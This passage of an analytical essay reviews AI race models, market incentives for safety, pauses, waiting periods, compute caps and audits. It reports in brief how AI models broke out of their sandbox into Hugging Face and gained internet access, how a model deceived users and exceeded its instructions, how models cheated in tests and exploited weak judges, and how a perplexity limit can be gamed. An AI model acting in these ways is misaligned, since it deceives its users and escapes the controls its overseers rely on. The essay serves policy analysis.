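The model also assumes that companies earn nothing from customers before the takeoff ends, that the danger stops when the takeoff does, and that each company's research share stays constant. Gan fixes the safety share too, instead of deriving it. Companies free to choose it would move compute from customers to safety, because customers bring them no revenue in the model. Anthropic reportedly uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety, which is close to the assumed 5 percent of all compute. The model doesn't explain why Anthropic's share is so low, but part of the reason must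 be that real customers pay.

Gan's finding that racing is faster than coordination is more reliable than the estimate of how much faster. It holds in every case Gan reports, and it would hold in almost any model in which leading is valuable and rivals share the damage.

### The case that markets reward safety

Customers don't want unsafe AI, and Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows how that can raise spending. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider and the agencies can both reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The cost of the accidents falls with the amount of training data $n$ as

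$$\frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $b$ measures how costly accidents are and $\beta$ how quickly training reduces them.

Here, the contest for first place leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so each has to keep up. With five agencies, moderately similar services and $\beta = 0.5$, Tsoy's formulas imply that they aim for a level of safety training 76 percent above the level that would maximize their joint profit.

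The provider's safety training helps every agency, but the provider has to bargain for its fees and gets only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little on that training. It spends more if customers pay by subscription than if they pay per token. Competition pushes the agencies to outdo one another but also shrinks their profits, which can lower total spending on safety.

These results are compatible with the race models. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and studies common, smaller errors that hurt the firm that makes them. Tsoy also studies competition between a provider's customers, while the race models concern competition between providers. A developer can face strong market pressure to stop its chatbot from insulting people but almost none to find out whether its next model has hidden aims.

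*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company uses its example and market-like pressure to make rivals more careful, including about the more serious risks. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, its risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry, and talented people prefer to work there. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

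A small change to the 2013 race model shows how much such rewards could matter. Suppose recruits and customers give a team back half of the score it loses by being safe. The safety level at which teams no longer gain by cutting corners then doubles. With an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two teams would go from 50 percent to full safety, and five teams from 20 to 40 percent. A reward large enough to bring two developers to full safety may therefore be far too small for five.

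Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He acknowledges a tension in his own Race to the Top strategy, which works best for the leading company, because a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. As Gan puts it, Anthropic has to compete hard for first place to have the influence that is supposed to make the contest safer. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check what it would have earned otherwise.

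### What the companies have done

Statements by company leaders fit the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both men meant what they said, the companies are racing mainly because they can't coordinate.

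Companies can make such statements without giving anything up, though, and slowing everyone down would benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it. Karpf thinks the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

Companies' use of their resources mostly supports the race models. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team far less compute than it had promised, according to people who knew the team. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report to avoid helping other developers, so competition directly made safety information scarcer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, scarcer information makes pacing harder.

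OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain with the race models, since the company gave up weeks at the frontier. The market argument explains it better, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would annoy customers. Holding it back may therefore have been good for business as well as safety.

If the market argument is right, the worst models should also catch up, at least on faults that customers notice. So far that has happened unevenly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, while some rivals' models cheated in at least half of their runs. The comparison came out only in December, so buyers have had little time to react. If those rates are still as high after a year of public rankings, customers probably care less about cheating than the market argument requires.

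There is good evidence that safety practices can spread. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised the same for OpenAI almost at once. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes an independent outside auditor or evaluator for each company. Staff opinion may have helped. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, the people Amodei's hiring argument is about, had signed a statement in favour of developing the tools to pace AI.

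But outside evaluators are cheap, as METR's work at Anthropic showed, and a company that copies the practice loses almost no ground to its rivals. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and lets each company develop as fast as it likes. In Gan's model it therefore does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. The Race to the Top seems to work well for inexpensive practices that outsiders can see. Nobody has yet shown that it can make companies give safety a much larger share of their compute.

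Restraint on speed is even harder to spread by example, because the first company to slow down may lose its lead before the others follow. Anthropic has begun to take voluntary steps toward such restraint, but Amodei also wants governments to help set the pace. Companies that agree to develop more slowly risk breaking competition law, so he has asked for an antitrust waiver in the United States. Constantin notes that no one in Europe could grant an equivalent waiver.

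## Delays, compute limits and safety quotas

A slowdown helps safety research only if that research continues while capability research slows. If a company halves the speed of capability research and its safety teams carry on as before, each step in capability gets twice as much safety work. If it stops both for a month, each step comes a month later with the same amount of safety work. Pauses, compute limits and minimum safety budgets differ a great deal in how much they increase safety work per step.

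### Pauses at OpenAI and a delay at Anthropic

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Under the current controls described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

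The September pause also interrupted evaluations, a form of safety work that shows a company what its models can do. But it lasted only 11 days, and the new controls should make later training runs safer as well.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said the reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

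The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capability leads, from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens of others had already made the same move (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project modelled its effect and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

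The main reason is that research and development continue. While the big training run waits, researchers can go on testing better methods on small models and improving the models they already have. The January run can use whatever they find, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. What Anthropic mainly loses is six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late costs about 2.4 days. If it would make research 30 percent faster, the cost is about 10 days. (This is a simplification of the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the delay.)

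The delay still allows six more weeks of preparation for the next model, which could matter a lot if the model turns out to be dangerous or someone tries to steal it. But the staff transfer probably matters more than the delay for the field's progress on aligning much stronger systems. Olson's count implies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have roughly 170 safety staff between them. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, two and a half extra days from each would add only about 1.2 person-years of work, which a hundred transferred people would supply in less than a week. Newcomers need time to become useful, and some will work on security instead of research, but their move also takes labour away from capabilities.

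### Waiting before using a new model for research

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this waiting period at 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies and lets an agency lengthen it.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal through the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. Their results are close to the project's own:

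| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
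| Capability research limited to 15% of compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The delay can exceed the wait because research slows during each wait, so the next model arrives later and then has to wait too. Researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. All of these estimates rely on one group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

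In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is less critical and calls the wait "non-negligible", partly because it lets a company practise the technique before adopting a longer wait.

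### What one company can achieve alone

Gan used the November racing model to work out what happens if one of three companies holds back. In the model, each company normally puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Capability share of the company that holds back | Its rivals' response | Risk if only that company holds back | Risk if all three hold back |
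|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the top row, one company almost stops capability research, and the risk falls 27 percent as much as it would if all three did. Most of this comes from removing the company's own third of the danger. Gan's equations imply that the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals changed nothing. The other four points come from the rivals slowing down, since each gains a little less from a lead when one competitor has dropped out.

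These are outputs of a model that assumes a 75 percent risk at the start, so they are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the possibility of a company pausing to get others to join. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution defends such a pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). The company would stop frontier training, or all capability research, and move the staff to alignment and products. If nobody followed, it would resume training. It could define the pause around its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals.

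Irving's version limits what the company can lose, but a rival that expects the company to resume may simply wait. The usual alternative is for companies to promise to pause once others do. Irving doubts this is easier, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing.

### Safety quotas

A safety quota would require every company to use at least a fixed share of its compute for safety. Gan compared three minimum shares. In the last column, the companies also follow the common pace that is best for them jointly.

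| Safety share | Capability share in a race | Left for customers | Risk in a race | Risk at a common pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A quota lowers the risk, but the companies respond by racing faster. The equations imply that the 25 percent quota would have cut the risk to about 46 percent if the companies had kept capability research at 50 percent, so the extra speed cancels about a quarter of the reduction. The bottom row also leaves nothing for customers. They bring in no revenue in the model, but a real company could not do without them.

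In this model, pace affects the risk much more than the quota does. Even a common pace that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months lowers the risk to 47 percent with safety's share still at 5 percent.

How much a quota achieves also depends on who gives up the compute, customers or capability research. Gan's October paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, is about this choice. The November formulas show why it matters. If a company starts with 50 percent for capabilities and 5 percent for safety, then raises safety to 25 percent, the speeds change as follows, with the starting speeds set to 1:

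| Source of the extra safety compute | Capability speed | Safety speed | Safety work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.00 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Capability research | 0.77 | 1.62 | 2.09 |
| Customers, who also give 25 points to capability research | 1.22 | 1.62 | 1.32 |

A rule that only sets a minimum for safety leaves this choice to the company. The company could also meet its quota with useless work, such as running the same evaluation a thousand times. A limit on capability research avoids this problem because it slows the frontier whatever the company does with the spare chips.

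### Moving compute away from capability research

Dean and Larsen's plan of November 17 sets such a limit. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with the invented company whose compute they had broken down by use:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
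| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows count as capability work, which falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute. By Gan's formulas, capability research would then run at 55 percent of its former speed and safety learning would be about 1.3 times as fast, giving 2.4 times as much safety work per step of capability progress. If all the freed compute went to customers and none to safety, there would still be 1.8 times as much safety work per step. Most of the benefit therefore comes from slowing capability research.

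The plan would work only if outsiders could check the shares. Dean and Larsen propose four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records the chip-hours of every job, who ran it, when and on which chips. For research it also keeps the code and data, and if an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent.
2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips to a common unit. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company estimates how many chips sat idle.
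3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
4. **Audit.** A third party verifies the report.

The random sample lets an auditor catch large-scale cheating with little work. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute went to capability research, 30 draws would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. The auditor would still have to recognize the project as capability research.

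A company could also rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the log, or gradually stretch the definition of harmless research without anyone lying outright. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not hold up under this kind of pressure. They argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports using 20 percent for capabilities might really use 26 percent, and its capability research would run at 63 percent of its original speed instead of 55 percent. The plan could still work with an error of that size. But the 6 percent is an estimate for a system that nobody has built, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of its compute shares.

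Most other limits depend on the same records of chip use. Lifland points out that a company could evade almost any restriction on research by using chips that nobody monitors. A waiting period, for example, does little to slow research if the company can run its new model as a researcher on unrecorded chips.

Growth is a bigger problem for the plan than measurement error. If a company's compute quadruples every year, then after about ten months 20 percent of its compute equals 66 percent of what it started with. Limiting the growth of compute would slow progress for longer. In the simple model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. The model leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up its own research without more chips, which is now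 one of people's main worries.

Dean and Larsen think the year gained by a 15 percent cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use that year to set up something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining a cap, which slows research at once, with waiting periods, which have more effect later.

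### A limit based on text prediction

OpenAI's proposal would limit the models themselves. In the post that published OpenAI's pretraining record, Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. If the limit held back capabilities as a whole, safety research would continue while frontier models stopped improving.

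*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a company could cheat a limit on how well its models predict text. The company could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its average loss would be infinite and it would comply with any such limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

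Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems the most serious, because models can learn to exploit weak judges during reinforcement learning.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that a perplexity limit doesn't cover training after pretraining. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a researcher as good as the best people, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Better pretraining methods would also accumulate unused, and a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once. They still support the limit as a first standard that companies could improve, but they prefer other ways of slowing down.

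### The White House Accord and Amodei's principles

Gan lists four requirements that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets for each of its six signatories: controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies don't have to publish what the auditors find. Audits could lead them to increase their safety spending or use it better, but the results for quotas suggest this would achieve little if the companies are free to speed up. Turning the four requirements into law would make them binding but still let each company decide how fast to develop its models.

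Amodei proposes that Congress go further. His five principles are:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license;
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's;
- a waiting period before a new model can help to build the next one;
- a power to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

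The first three would mostly produce information, while the other two could change how much safety work accompanies each step. The power to block comes closest to meeting Carlsmith's condition that the frontier stay within the safety range, but somebody has to judge where that range ends. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects its decisions to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. He would rather cap compute, which doesn't require that judgment.

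IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, incentives would steer its resources towards other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. This avoids slowing companies down before the danger appears, but it relies on noticing the danger in time.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

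### How a weak rule can backfire

A safety rule can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it, for instance into a medical chatbot. The developer brings safety up to a level $\beta_0$, and the specialist raises it to $\beta_1$. They share revenue that grows with the final level of safety, and each pays for its own work:

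$$U_G = \delta r \beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\, r \beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

$U_G$ is the developer's profit, $U_D$ is the specialist's, $\delta$ is the developer's share of revenue, and $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the size of revenue and costs.

With $r = 4$, an equal split and $c_0 = c_1 = 1$, each company adds one unit of safety when there is no regulation. The product's safety reaches 2, and the developer earns a profit of 3. If a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 1.6, which is below the unregulated level, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist must make up the difference. The developer's profit then rises to 3.2, and the product's safety falls to 1.6.

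Setting a minimum for the developer as well prevents this. If the developer has to reach 1.2, the specialist still adds one unit and the product ends up at 2.2. With a slightly different split of the revenue, both companies would be better off than with no regulation, because each benefits from the other's commitment.

Laufer and colleagues' result is a good reason to regulate frontier developers directly, as Amodei's principles would, instead of regulating only the businesses that use their models. The result comes from a model of ordinary product safety, though, and it doesn't mean that every weak rule does harm.

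### Foreign rivals

Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The year's delay that Dean and Larsen expect from their cap could use up that lead. This is one reason Amodei rejects a full pause and wants export controls to slow China down. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the lead allows, so the United States needs an international agreement. He would pause as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

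The objection often assumes that a rival will race whatever happens. Carlsmith gives an example in which the rival might hold back. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other country does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the other country rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too. If it holds back, rushing raises your own risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. So both countries can prefer to wait, as long as each trusts the other to wait too. The example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

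Countries' trust in each other would depend on verification. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that countries could check claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference and not training", and reports that researchers are already developing and piloting tools to do so. Carlsmith warns that an international system strong enough to enforce restraint could also concentrate power dangerously.

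The threat from rivals therefore limits how long one country can slow down alone, but it is a much weaker argument against short delays. If a 14-day wait shortens a lead of 6 to 12 months by about a month, most of the lead remains.

### Lost benefits

Delay also postpones cures and other benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, that a pause would probably end it, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a pause lasting a very long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

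Suppose someone expects 50 years of benefits from advanced AI if all goes well, and none after a catastrophe. A year's delay would take away a fiftieth of those benefits, so by a rough calculation it is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. In Gan's model, a shared delay of up to a year lowers that chance by 28 percentage points. But the losses from delay would fall very unevenly, since people who are seriously ill now could lose everything they had hoped for.

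Moving compute to other uses gives up fewer benefits than stopping. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 21 to 52 percent, so people could use existing models much more while they waited for better ones.

### Safety research that needs frontier models

A slowdown could also deprive safety researchers of the strong models they need to study, though how serious this is depends on the rule. Anthropic's waiting period bars using a new model only for capability research, so safety teams can use it from the first day. For two weeks they can study the new model and also have a better research assistant than capability researchers do.

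A compute cap restricts safety research more when that research also improves capabilities, because Dean and Larsen count all of it as capability work. Such mixed projects would take up half of a 20 percent cap if they used 10 percent of a company's compute. The company might cut the projects that matter most for safety and keep those that improve its products. A regulator could give mixed projects a separate allowance, but auditors would have to monitor it closely, since every capability team would want to qualify.

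Carlsmith similarly argues that a ban on nearly all AI development could also stop the alignment research it was meant to gain time for, including research that AI systems would do themselves. He supports restraint but disagrees with advocates who want the field to abandon technical safety work and campaign for restraint instead.

For a related reason, Gan's model probably overstates the value of a very long delay. It assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing at the same rate during a pause and protects every later AI system. But researchers may run out of useful things to learn from the systems they have, and some of what they learn won't apply to stronger ones. They may therefore learn more from a slow advance, with time to study each new system, than from a complete stop of the same length.
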